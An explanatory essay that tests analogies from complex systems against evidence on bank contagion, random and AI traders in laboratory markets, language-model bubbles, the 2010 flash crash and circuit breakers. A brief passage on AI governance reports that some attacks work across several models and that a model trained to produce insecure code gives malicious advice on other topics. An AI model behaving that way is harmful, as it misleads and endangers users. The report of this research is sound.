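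Banking theory has a similar result. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved that in their mathematical model, spreading loans over many banks protects the system against small losses but makes it more fragile once losses pass a threshold. When losses are large, the system is safer if banks form groups that owe each other little. This supports modularity, but only as protection against large losses. *Pathways towards instability in financial networks* (2016) reports that links can also do harm when growing numbers of contracts create closed loops of banks that amplify each other's distress.

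Simple networks still have some value. The blogger Jason Collins, in *Banking as an ecosystem* (2011), objected that a paper plane can still teach something about flight even if nobody can scale it up to a 747. That is a fair defence of using the network to find ideas, but Johnson's complaint was about going straight from those ideas to rules.

### What happened to the proposals

Several of the proposals are now part of banking regulation. International standards require extra capital from the banks most important to the financial system, and let regulators raise capital requirements during booms. Britain made its largest banks separate everyday banking from investment banking, and the United States restricted banks' trading on their own account. Regulators also limit how much a bank can risk on any one counterparty. Glasserman and Young (2015), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, give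 the international limit as 25% of a bank's core capital, with a stricter limit of 15% proposed for the largest banks.

Not all of this came from ecology. When the paper appeared, the American trading restrictions and the move to central clearing were already under way, and Britain had set up a commission on splitting banks. It is also easy to argue for more capital without mentioning food webs. The rules less clearly reflect the more distinctive proposal, to encourage diversity among banks. *Ecosystems perspective on financial networks* (2013) suggests that regulation in developed countries may make banks more alike.

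The best tests use data on what real banks owe each other. *The decline of solvency contagion risk* (Bardoscia, Barucca and colleagues, 2017) studied the British banking system from 2008 to 2015 and included the losses lenders suffer when a borrower merely becomes more likely to default. The risk from this kind of contagion fell to a negligible level because banks had more capital and smaller exposures to each other. The distribution of capital seemed to matter as well as the total.

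This fits the super-spreader proposal, and so does a later Bank of England study, *Solvency distress contagion risk* (Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson, 2021). It found that as banks form more links, contagion risk first rises and then falls. Networks shaped like real ones, with few links spread unevenly, are especially vulnerable if all the banks have similar size and capital. In Britain, though, the large and well-connected banks hold relatively more capital, which counteracts this vulnerability.

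Haldane and May also seem to have been right that falling asset prices matter more than unpaid loans between banks. Glasserman and Young describe the days after Lehman's collapse as closer to a run on short-term funding than to a chain of defaults. Their *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* estimated that network effects add little to expected losses unless, among other things, banks differ greatly in size. Covi and Škrinjarić's *Beyond the sum of its parts* (2025) simulated the seven largest British banks using data from 2015 to 2024. The average chance that a bank would default within a year rose from 0.43% before banks reacted to losses to 0.7% afterwards. Hurried asset sales contributed more to the risk than shortages of cash, because the banks held large cash reserves.

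The evidence on diversity is thinner. Haldane and May noted that the largest banks were in much more trouble than the largest hedge funds, which they took to be more diverse. But in August 2007 many hedge funds that traded by algorithm lost heavily within days, because they held similar shares and sold them at the same time. This supports the claim that similarity is dangerous, but it makes hedge funds a poor example of diversity. Haldane and May's caution about clearing houses was also partly justified. The Office of Financial Research's *Working Paper Explores Literature on Financial Networks and Interconnectedness* (2015) cites a finding that large members can pose a growing risk to the clearing house itself.

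The comparison helped people ask good questions, such as which banks could bring down others and whether they all held the same assets. It was much less useful as a source of general laws, because whether complexity causes instability depended on details that researchers had to measure in banks.

### Applying the same standard to AI

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) draw on complex systems to argue that regulators should intervene early and on a large scale, keep adapting the rules, and act at risk thresholds that do not require complete evidence. Johnson would ask what measurements of AI itself support these proposals.

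Adaptive rules have the best support. The computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. As developers add computing power and data, a model's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve, but particular abilities are much harder to forecast. For example, OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, while earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain beyond AI for at least several years. Regulators can see from this forecasting record, without complexity theory, that a fixed list of dangerous abilities would soon be out of date.

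It is less clear that adaptable rules work better in practice. Kolt and colleagues argue this mainly from climate and environmental policy, but rules that are easy to change are also easy to remove. Their examples of adaptable governance include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The case for large-scale action rests partly on measurements. Many products use the same few models, so one defect can appear in all of them. Researchers have also found that some attacks work on several models, and that a model that produces insecure code tends to give malicious advice on other subjects too. This resembles the problem of banks that hold the same assets, and is a reason to want automatic responses across many systems, like circuit breakers on stock exchanges.

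However, a shared defect is different from a chain of failures. If a thousand firms use the same faulty model, they can all fail without affecting one another, and correcting the model may be enough. But regulators need barriers between firms if one firm's failure causes the next. Kolt and colleagues' evidence for chains comes mostly from outside AI, such as power cuts that disable the internet and so cause more power cuts. Their example of an AI that mismanages a wastewater plant, harming people and marine life, is hypothetical.

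The argument for early intervention depends much more on resemblance. Its main comparison is with a pandemic, in which a lockdown does the most good before anyone has complete information. Kolt and colleagues argue that the losses from delay often multiply, while the losses from acting early only add up. If so, the difference can be large, since a harm of 1 that doubles every week reaches 1,024 after ten weeks, while one that grows by 1 every week reaches only 11. Epidemiologists can estimate a disease's doubling time by counting cases. The paper gives no doubling time for any harm from AI, and the growth of computing power cannot replace one because it measures an input to AI, not the resulting damage.

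Johnson warned that a result can easily reverse, and feedback loops in AI are an example. Training models on text that other models wrote can make them worse, and Kolt and colleagues warn that errors may build up from one generation to the next. But they also note that such synthetic data was central to building reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. A regulator who knew only that AI had a feedback loop could not tell whether to restrict that loop.

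The proposed thresholds are partly measurable. One suggestion is to tighten safety standards as soon as interim tests reveal a dangerous ability, before the final results arrive. These tests at least examine the AI system itself. How much evidence should be enough depends on how quickly harm could spread, and Kolt and colleagues leave that question to future work in specific settings. The Bank of England's researchers could study contagion because they had data on what each British bank owed the others. For AI, regulators would need to know which hospitals, utilities and trading firms depend on which models, and how long each could manage without them.

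## Markets with random, human and AI traders

In Haldane and May's simplified network, what happened to a bank depended mostly on its links to other banks and very little on how clever its managers were. The same could be true of markets. If a market's behaviour comes mainly from its rules, what economists have learned from human traders should also apply to AI agents, but if it comes from how the traders think, researchers have to study the agents first. They can test this by keeping the rules fixed and replacing the traders, and have tried people, random number generators and language models.

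### The double auction

Many stock exchanges use a double auction, in which buyers can post bids (the prices they offer to pay) and sellers can post asks (the prices they offer to accept) at any moment. A new bid usually has to be higher than the best current bid, and a new ask lower than the best current ask. A trade takes place when a buyer accepts an ask or a seller accepts a bid. Everyone can see the best current bid and ask and the prices of past trades.

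In laboratory markets, the experimenter privately tells each buyer what a unit of an imaginary good is worth to them, and each seller what a unit costs. A buyer who values a unit at $3 and gets it for $2 earns $1. Economic theory predicts that prices will settle at the equilibrium price, where buyers want exactly as many units as sellers are willing to sell. No trader has enough information to calculate this price, so the experiment raises, on a small scale, Friedrich Hayek's question of how prices coordinate people who each know only their own circumstances.

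In 1962, the economist Vernon Smith described such a market with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The theory predicted six trades at $2.00. The first trading period had five trades, all below $2.00, but over the next four periods the prices and the number of trades moved towards the prediction. *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2006) reports that later experiments found the same with as few as three to five traders on each side.

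### Random traders

Shyam Sunder came across evidence that markets can be efficient even when traders don't try to make money or learn from experience. He was teaching a course on computerised trading, which many people had blamed for the 1987 stock market crash. As Sunder recalls in *The importance of structural rationality*, his students first traded by hand, and prices quickly settled near the predicted range of $82 to $86. They then wrote programs to trade for them, and prices reached the same range but fluctuated more. The students wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and Dhananjay Gode wrote one with a single line of code that chose prices at random. A market of 12 copies achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this. They found and fixed many bugs, but the result did not change.

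Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared three kinds of trader under the same auction rules:

- People traded as in earlier experiments.
- Unconstrained programs chose every bid and ask at random between 0 and 200, even if the trade would lose them money.
- Constrained programs also chose at random, but a buyer never bid more than the unit was worth to it, and a seller never asked for less than its cost.

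Neither kind of program remembered past prices, learned anything or tried to increase its profit.

With unconstrained programs, prices jumped around and never settled. With people, they soon stayed close to equilibrium. With constrained programs, prices were scattered at the start of each trading period and moved towards equilibrium by the end. This happened because of the order in which the programs traded, not because they learned. A buyer with a high value can bid anywhere in a wide range, so it tends to make high bids and trade early, and the same goes for sellers with low costs. The traders who remain have values and costs nearer the equilibrium price, which leaves less room for prices to vary. Prices scatter again when the next period starts and everyone has new units to trade.

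Gode and Sunder also measured allocative efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the largest possible total. It averaged 78.3% with unconstrained programs, 98.7% with constrained programs and 97.6% with people.

Suppose two buyers value a unit at 10 and 6, and two sellers have costs of 3 and 8. The best outcome is a single trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 3, with a gain of 10 − 3 = 7. The price determines how they split this gain but does not change the total.

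If the programs are unconstrained and have enough time, all four trade. However they pair up, the total gain is

(10 + 6) − (3 + 8) = 5,

so efficiency is 5/7, or 71%. Under the no-loss rule, the buyer at 6 can never trade with the seller at 8. Efficiency is 100% if the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 3. It is 71% if the traders pair up the other way, with gains of 10 − 8 = 2 and 6 − 3 = 3.

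The auction makes the better pairing more likely because it matches the highest bid with the lowest ask, and a buyer who can bid up to 10 will usually outbid one who has to stop at 6. If all four traders name random prices in each round, with asks of up to 20, until no more trades are possible, the better pairing happens about 81% of the time. Efficiency averages about 94%.

Gode and Sunder later worked out how much individual rules contribute. Imagine a seller who takes the highest of many random bids. One buyer values the good at 1, and a large crowd of others value it at only v. The highest bid from the crowd will be close to v, so it beats the first buyer's bid with probability v. When that happens, the market loses 1 − v. The expected loss is therefore

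v(1 − v) ≤ 1/4,

and average efficiency cannot fall below 75%. If v is high the wrong buyer often wins, but little is lost, and if v is low the wrong buyer rarely wins. None of the bidders makes this trade-off, which comes entirely from the rule that the highest bid wins. According to Sunder, the minimum rises to 81% when sellers name prices too, but it is only 50% if the auction stops after one round.

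### Objections and replies

Gode and Sunder called the no-loss rule a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no real market has such a rule. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but it can't stop a buyer with $100 from bidding $80 for something worth $60 to her, because it doesn't know what the thing is worth to her. The rule therefore describes how traders behave, and refusing to trade at a loss is a form of rationality. They add that economists had already proved a similar result in 1975. If traders make random proposals but never agree to anything that leaves them worse off, a simple trading process ends in an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing.

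The rule does belong to the traders, but it requires very little of them. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, places the constrained programs between rational and mindless, since they only make trades that benefit them but do not look for the best ones. She also points out that the programs had to trade their most valuable units first, which is sensible behaviour that the auction does not require. An AI agent could fail to meet even these conditions. If it misunderstood how much its owner wanted something, it might overpay, and the auction's rules would not prevent this.

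The claim about prices has held up less well than the claim about efficiency. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetric. For example, if every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more sellers than buyers, competition should push the price down to 50. But random sellers ask for anything between 50 and 200, so almost every trade takes place above 50 and the average stays above it too. In Gode and Sunder's markets, the errors above and below equilibrium happened to balance.

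Individual prices vary a lot among random traders, even when the average price is right. Gjerstad and Shachat report a typical standard deviation of 8.53 within a trading period for constrained random traders, compared with 1.70 for people. The figure was 1.74 for a program that estimates from past offers which prices others will accept. It therefore takes some learning to make prices settle, but not much. Cliff and Bruten reached a similar conclusion with programs that adjust their profit margins after recent offers and trades. These came much closer to the human results than random traders did.

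The efficiency result also has limits. Duffy describes an experiment in which traders received a new unit as soon as they traded one. The best buyers and sellers therefore never left the market, and the range of prices never narrowed. Prices among random traders stayed random, while people easily found the equilibrium. In another experiment, sellers paid a large cost to take part. People became less efficient, and random traders were much less efficient than people.

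In the 1993 design, every trade cancels all outstanding offers, so everyone draws a new random price. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that without these new draws, refusing losses is not enough for high efficiency. Learning then improves efficiency sharply, whereas it slightly reduced efficiency in the original design. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* also reproduced the 1993 results and found that they depended on an unnoticed assumption about how the market works. These findings count against the idea that any double auction is enough for high efficiency, and they show how much the detailed rules matter.

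Some evidence suggests that the result holds beyond one unusual design. Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004), in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, extended it to an economy where traders exchange two goods. *Institution vs. Behavior* (2023) weakened the enforcement of four auction rules at random and found that prices and efficiency changed substantially only when enforcement became very unreliable. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, used London Stock Exchange data to test a simulation in which traders place orders at random. The simulation predicts statistical properties of the market from how often orders arrive, without modeling traders' strategies.

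Efficiency also doesn't measure who gets the gains, so a market can be almost perfectly efficient while one group of traders takes most of the money from another. *ZIP60* cites a 2001 study in which Cliff's simple learning programs outperformed the people they traded with.

### When traders can resell

Buyers in these experiments cannot resell what they buy, so a unit is worth the same to them whatever they expect others to do. Shares can be resold, so someone may sensibly pay more for a share than it will ever earn in dividends if they expect to sell it for even more. In laboratory asset markets, this often leads to bubbles, in which the price climbs far above the asset's value and then crashes. These bubbles form even though participants have all the information they need to calculate that value.

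Very simple programs can produce bubbles too. Duffy and Utku Ünver had programs choose their asking prices by

a = (1 − α)u + αp,

where u is a random number, p is the average price in the previous period and α is how strongly the program follows that price. They used a similar formula for bids and made selling gradually more likely than buying. After they had tuned settings such as α to fit human data, the simulated bubbles and crashes were comparable to those among people.

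A bubble therefore needs traders who follow past prices, but it doesn't need greed or excitement. The same programs could behave quite differently with a different α, which the auction's rules don't determine. Whether AI agents cause bubbles therefore depends on the agents, and two recent studies have tried to find out whether language models do.

### Language models that buy and sell

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had language models trade in an asset market that reliably produces bubbles when people trade in it. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 periods, cash earns 5% interest and a share pays either 0.4 or 1, with equal probability. After the last period, every share converts into 14 units of cash. The average payment of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a share bought for 14 has the same expected return as cash. Paying more than 14 only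 makes sense for someone who expects to sell at a higher price.

All traders submitted their orders at once, and a computer set the price at which the most shares would change hands. The models could also write themselves notes about their plans and what they had learned, to read in later periods.

The study tested six models available in 2024, with 20 copies of the same model in each market, and compared them with 19 markets of people. The average human price had a root-mean-square error of about 21, more than the share was worth. The error was less than 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It was about 5 for GPT-3.5, the highest of the six models, and prices in that market rose steadily without crashing. Markets of Grok-2 and Mistral Large had small bubbles followed by crashes, while Gemini 1.5 Pro traded below the true value for a long time.

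The researchers then put four copies of each model into the same market. In two of the three runs, prices stayed near 14. The third had a clear bubble, but it peaked lower than bubbles in human markets. The models' average final wealth ranged only from about 669 to 690, so none of them profited much at the others' expense.

Henning and colleagues also concluded that language models use less varied strategies than people, because copies of a model ended up with similar amounts of wealth. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a trade barely changes either side's expected wealth when the price stays close to 14. Even traders with very different strategies will then finish with similar amounts. Comparing the traders' orders would be a better test.

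The instructions told the models that shares would pay 14 at the end and warned them about buying for more than that. This probably helped them, but people received matching instructions and still produced much larger bubbles.

### Language models that forecast

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found much larger bubbles in a different kind of market. Six agents each play an adviser to a pension fund and forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. They don't trade. A formula sets the price from their forecasts:

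price now = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is the asset's true value. If everyone keeps forecasting 100, the price is 103/1.05, or about 98. A high forecast therefore raises the price and turns out to be nearly correct, whereas in Grunberg and Modigliani's problem it led wheat farmers to plant more, which lowered the price.

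The agents earn up to 1,300 points per period for accurate forecasts, and nothing if they miss by more than 7. Six agents who all kept forecasting 100 would earn over 90% of the maximum, even though the asset is worth only 60. Forecasts cannot exceed 1,000, but agents learn this only if they try to forecast a higher number.

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, with six copies of one model in each market, and compared the results with human results from 2008. They defined a bubble as a price that stayed above 300 for at least three periods. The table shows the human markets, the five models that produced bubbles and two that did not.

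| Traders | Markets with a bubble | Average highest price | Periods for the price to halve after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 of 6 | 790 | 3.2 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 of 17 | 954 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 919 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 913 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 810 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 428 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 of 6 | 61 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 | – |

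Gemini-2.5-Flash also stayed at the true value. The other seven models produced no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

The researchers suggest that bubbles require models of middling ability, because a weak model cannot extend an accelerating trend and a strong one calculates that the asset is worth 60. Results from Qwen3-14B partly support this. It produced bubbles when it could reason before answering but not when the researchers turned its reasoning off, so in this case more reasoning made the market less stable. Ability cannot be the whole explanation, though, since o3 is a capable model and produced a bubble every time. The researchers think a model must also tend to make aggressive forecasts.

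Markets that mixed models were much harder to predict. One combination contained two models that always caused bubbles by themselves and four that never did, and bubbles formed in about half of its 50 runs. In 12% of runs, the first 25 periods were fairly calm and a bubble came later.

Some models also changed their behaviour depending on the other traders. When each was placed with five copies of Qwen3-14B, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini began by forecasting 60, lost points and then started to follow the trend. GPT-5 Mini did so cautiously, and the bubbles grew more slowly. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict the others' forecasts, and it made the bubbles rise and collapse faster. Although it had been perfectly stable among its own copies, it made this market more volatile because doing so earned more points. It earned 536 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini in the same position.

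Several models seem to have encountered the original experiment in training. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which was not in its instructions. Saxena and colleagues argue that this familiarity did not drive the results, since no model knew how high the human bubbles had gone or copied the human results exactly. Their argument is less convincing for the three models that stayed near 60, because all three showed some knowledge of the experiment or its result, which could have helped them find the right price. However, o3 also recognised the experiment and still produced bubbles.

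### Do the two studies conflict?

Saxena and colleagues present their bubbles as a challenge to the finding that language models keep markets stable. The studies disagree about how far that finding generalises, but they tested different language models, and their markets reward different things. In the first study, shares have a known final value of 14, so an agent that buys at 30 and holds to the end loses money. Agents in the second study make forecasts but never own anything, and they have no final payment to reason back from. If the others forecast 500, an agent does best by forecasting close to 500 too.

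People produce bubbles in both designs, so the design alone does not determine whether a bubble forms. It could matter more for language models, which may be better at using a stated final value. Neither study ran the same models in both markets, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from the models or the design. In both studies, though, the same mixture of models produced a bubble in some runs and not in others.

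### What carries over from people to AI

High efficiency in a simple goods market is the result most plausibly due to the market's rules. It appears with both people and random programs, and there is a mathematical reason to expect it. An economist could therefore predict that AI agents would also trade goods efficiently in a double auction, knowing only that the agents avoid losses and that the auction resembles the ones in the experiments. Efficiency here is measured by the traders' own valuations, so the prediction does not cover harm to anyone outside the market.

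Prices are stable only if traders learn, though the learning can be very simple. How the gains are shared depends on who is better at trading. Bubbles depend on what traders expect and how they respond to each other, and results on bubbles from one language model are a poor guide even to another model. A bank that wanted to know whether its AI traders would make a market less stable would have to test them together with the kinds of traders they will meet, because it could not rely on experiments with people or on tests of each model by itself.

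## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within about five minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. No news explained the fall. Much of the trading came from computer programs, which were far simpler than language models but faster than any person. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

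### Minute by minute

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000 and traded only on one electronic exchange in Chicago. Prices had been falling all day, and buy orders waiting on the exchange fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to under 50,000 by mid-afternoon. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes the investigation from inside the SEC.

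At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule treats heavy trading as a sign of plenty of buyers. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose software holds contracts only briefly before reselling them. Each resale added to the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 19 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

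Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:40, buy orders for only about 15,000 contracts remained. High-frequency traders then began to sell what they had accumulated, and the price fell about 3% between 2:41 and the end of 2:44. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The joint report calls this a "hot potato" effect. The traders were mostly passing contracts among themselves, so the high volume did not mean that buyers were easy to find.

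By 2:45:28 buy orders had fallen to about 1,000 contracts. Terrence Duffy (2010), of the exchange's owner, CME Group, told the US Senate that sales of 1,100 contracts had pushed the index down 12.75 points (a little over 1%) in about half a second. The exchange's computers then stopped trading for five seconds, because the next trades could have set off a chain of automatic sales. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction like the one that starts each day. The price steadied, began to rise and was nearly back to its earlier level by 3:08.

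The worst trades in individual shares came after the futures had started to recover. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. When there were no ordinary buyers left, some sell orders were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder bids of a penny or so. Dealers posted these to meet a formal duty to quote a price and never expected anyone to accept them.

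Berman's colleagues interviewed the firms that had stopped buying. Many had automatic limits on losses or risk, and could not tell whether prices were really moving that fast or their data were wrong. They could not trade on wrong data, and did not necessarily want to trade even if the data were right. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% one minute, and no one bought enough at that price to stop the fall. They were down 36% the next minute, then rose more than 25% within five minutes.

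### How a fall in price causes more selling

The feedback loop is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose that selling a tenth of the waiting buy orders lowers the price by 1%. Suppose also that every 1% fall triggers sales of another 4,000 contracts, some from firms that have reached their risk limits and some from stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a set level. If a 1% fall triggers a further fall of m%, the total after all the rounds is

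1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m),

as long as m is less than 1. The table uses Berman's figures for the number of buy orders and, for simplicity, keeps that number fixed while the selling continues.

| Buy orders waiting | Sales that lower the price by 1% | Further fall after a 1% fall (m) | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 0.8% | 5% |
| 15,000 | 1,500 | 2.7% | Each round is bigger than the last |

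The sellers follow the same rule in every row, but it is harmless in the morning and causes a crash by 2:40 because fewer buyers are waiting. This also suggests why a five-second pause could be enough to stop the crash. The pause halts the rounds of selling while new buy orders arrive, which can bring m back below 1.

### What the high-frequency traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied over 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini that week. They classified 16 as high-frequency traders based on their behaviour in the three days before the crash, so that the crash could not influence the choice. Those accounts responded to price changes on 6 May in much the same way as before, even while the price collapsed. The pattern did change for the slower market makers, who also buy and resell during the day.

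High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. All the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000, while in the minutes before the crash investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than others wanted to buy. The intermediaries had always kept their holdings small, which caused no trouble on an ordinary day. The high-frequency traders made things worse near the end, when they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further. But Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim to measure how much of the fall these sales caused, because prices and traders' holdings affect each other.

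Berman reaches a similar view for shares. His data do not support the theory that high-frequency firms started a wave of selling, or the industry's claim that they steadied prices. The firms "did ride that wave down". The two accounts are not fully independent, because the joint report drew on an early version of the Kirilenko study.

A regulator who had tested each high-frequency program separately, looking for unusual behaviour, might therefore have found nothing wrong.

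### The dispute over Navinder Sarao

In 2015 the American government charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with helping to cause the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He admitted to manipulating the market. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program ran for over four hours on the day of the crash. It kept large sell orders at least three or four price steps above the best asking price and moved them whenever the market moved, so they were almost never filled. The orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders on the exchange.

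In its charges, the CFTC (2015) alleged only that Sarao contributed to an imbalance of orders, which contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that he caused it. They analysed the full record of orders, to the millisecond, and found that orders as far from the current price as his have little or no relationship to later prices. In their view, Waddell & Reed's sale in an already nervous market is enough to explain the crash.

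The timing also counts against the charge. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, and the steepest part of the fall began a minute or two later. Removing false sell orders should, if anything, have raised the price, although buyers who had left because of them might not have returned. His admission adds little, because he knew what he had done but had no special knowledge of how thousands of others reacted. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

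Aldrich and colleagues cannot rule out that some programs watched orders far from the current price and withdrew because of Navinder Sarao's. They argue that even if this happened, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen the result, since any of millions of actions that day might have set off the crash. The comparison with chaotic weather works fairly well here. Knowing that buy orders had nearly run out is more useful than knowing which order came last before the crash.

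### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a theory of such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

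Perrow calls an accident "normal" if a system's design makes it bound to happen eventually, even if rarely. He thinks such accidents happen in systems with two properties. Their interactions are complex, meaning parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning the links between parts are so fast and direct that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A nuclear plant has both properties, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled.

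The stock market of 2010 also had complex interactions and tight coupling. Nobody had planned for the selling program to treat resales between high-frequency traders as a sign of demand, and the firms that withdrew did not understand what was happening. The final drop took half a second. The pause in trading worked, which also fits the theory, because a pause loosens the coupling.

The accidents Perrow describes, however, usually start with several parts failing, whereas in 2010 hardly anything failed. The selling program followed its rule, and the firms' risk limits worked as intended. Later events weaken the argument that the rule was itself the fault, because it ignored the price, and that the lesson is simply to write better selling programs. In October 2014, the price of US government bonds shot up and fell back within minutes, and regulators found no single cause. Kirilenko and his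 co-authors write in a summary for the LSE's business blog that this episode reopened the debate over whether automated markets are vulnerable, after a period when the 2010 crash had seemed isolated.

The theory is hard to refute, as the safety researcher Andrew Hopkins argued in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999). Perrow gives no reliable way to measure complexity or coupling, so people can easily decide that a system had both after it has failed. A good safety record does not count against the theory either, because an accident may still happen. Other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They credited training and a habit of reporting small errors. Perrow's supporters can answer that those organisations have been lucky, or that their systems are less complex than they look.

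A fairer test for markets would rank exchanges by how fast and closely connected their trading is, then count the crashes that follow. Without such a ranking, "normal accident" describes 6 May well but gives no probability of a similar crash. Aldrich and colleagues come closer to a prediction with a simulation in which the risk depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up waiting orders to slower investors who trade on what they think shares are worth.

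Perrow warned that safety devices can cause problems themselves because they add new parts and interactions. The safeguards introduced after the flash crash tested this warning.

### Circuit breakers after 2010

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when a price moves too far. The United States had one for the whole market, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger it. Many firms had their own, which did harm because they took effect at different times. Berman compares this to a stadium in which half the crowd stands up and blocks the other half's view.

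Within months, the SEC approved a trial in which all exchanges would pause any S&P 500 share that moved 10% in five minutes, and later extended it to more shares and some funds. A system called limit up–limit down began replacing it in 2013. For large companies, trades during most of the day must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes, which also prevents trades at a penny. If the price stays stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, all exchanges pause the share for five minutes.

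On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the new system halted trading 1,278 times in 471 securities. Most were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares but trade like a single share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper. But many shares had not yet opened for trading that morning and others were halted, so dealers could not tell what the funds were worth and held off trading them. Some funds briefly fell by about a third, while the shares they held fell far less. After a halt, the system set new limits around the low reopening price, so a fund that recovered quickly could hit its upper limit and be halted again.

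Each halt followed its rule, but together the halts removed the information that traders needed to correct prices. Perrow's warning therefore looks right, although this failure was milder than shares trading at a penny. Exchanges later changed how securities reopen after a halt. The market-wide circuit breaker, which now pauses trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall, did so four times in March 2020. Trading resumed each time, but nobody knows what would have happened without the pauses.

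There is some doubt about whether the five-second pause in trading caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that public reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund were increasingly delayed as the crash developed. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a "delayed" label, and the recovery started almost immediately. Traders may have left because the data confused them and returned when the label explained the confusion. Berman's interviews are evidence against this, because most of the firms that withdrew used direct data from the exchanges. The pause is still the better explanation, but a single crash is not enough evidence to be sure.

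### Would a pause work on AI agents?

Central banks have become more worried about AI trading. In *Engaging with the machine*, an earlier speech as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden did not think the Bank yet needed to change its approach of applying the same rules to every technology. By June 2026, in *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) was asking whether markets need circuit breakers or "kill switches" that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also said people could not realistically approve everything AI agents do.

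The main worry is that AI agents will react alike. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve warned about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a similar warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee. In November 2026 the committee considered agents that respond to similar information or interact across firms (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

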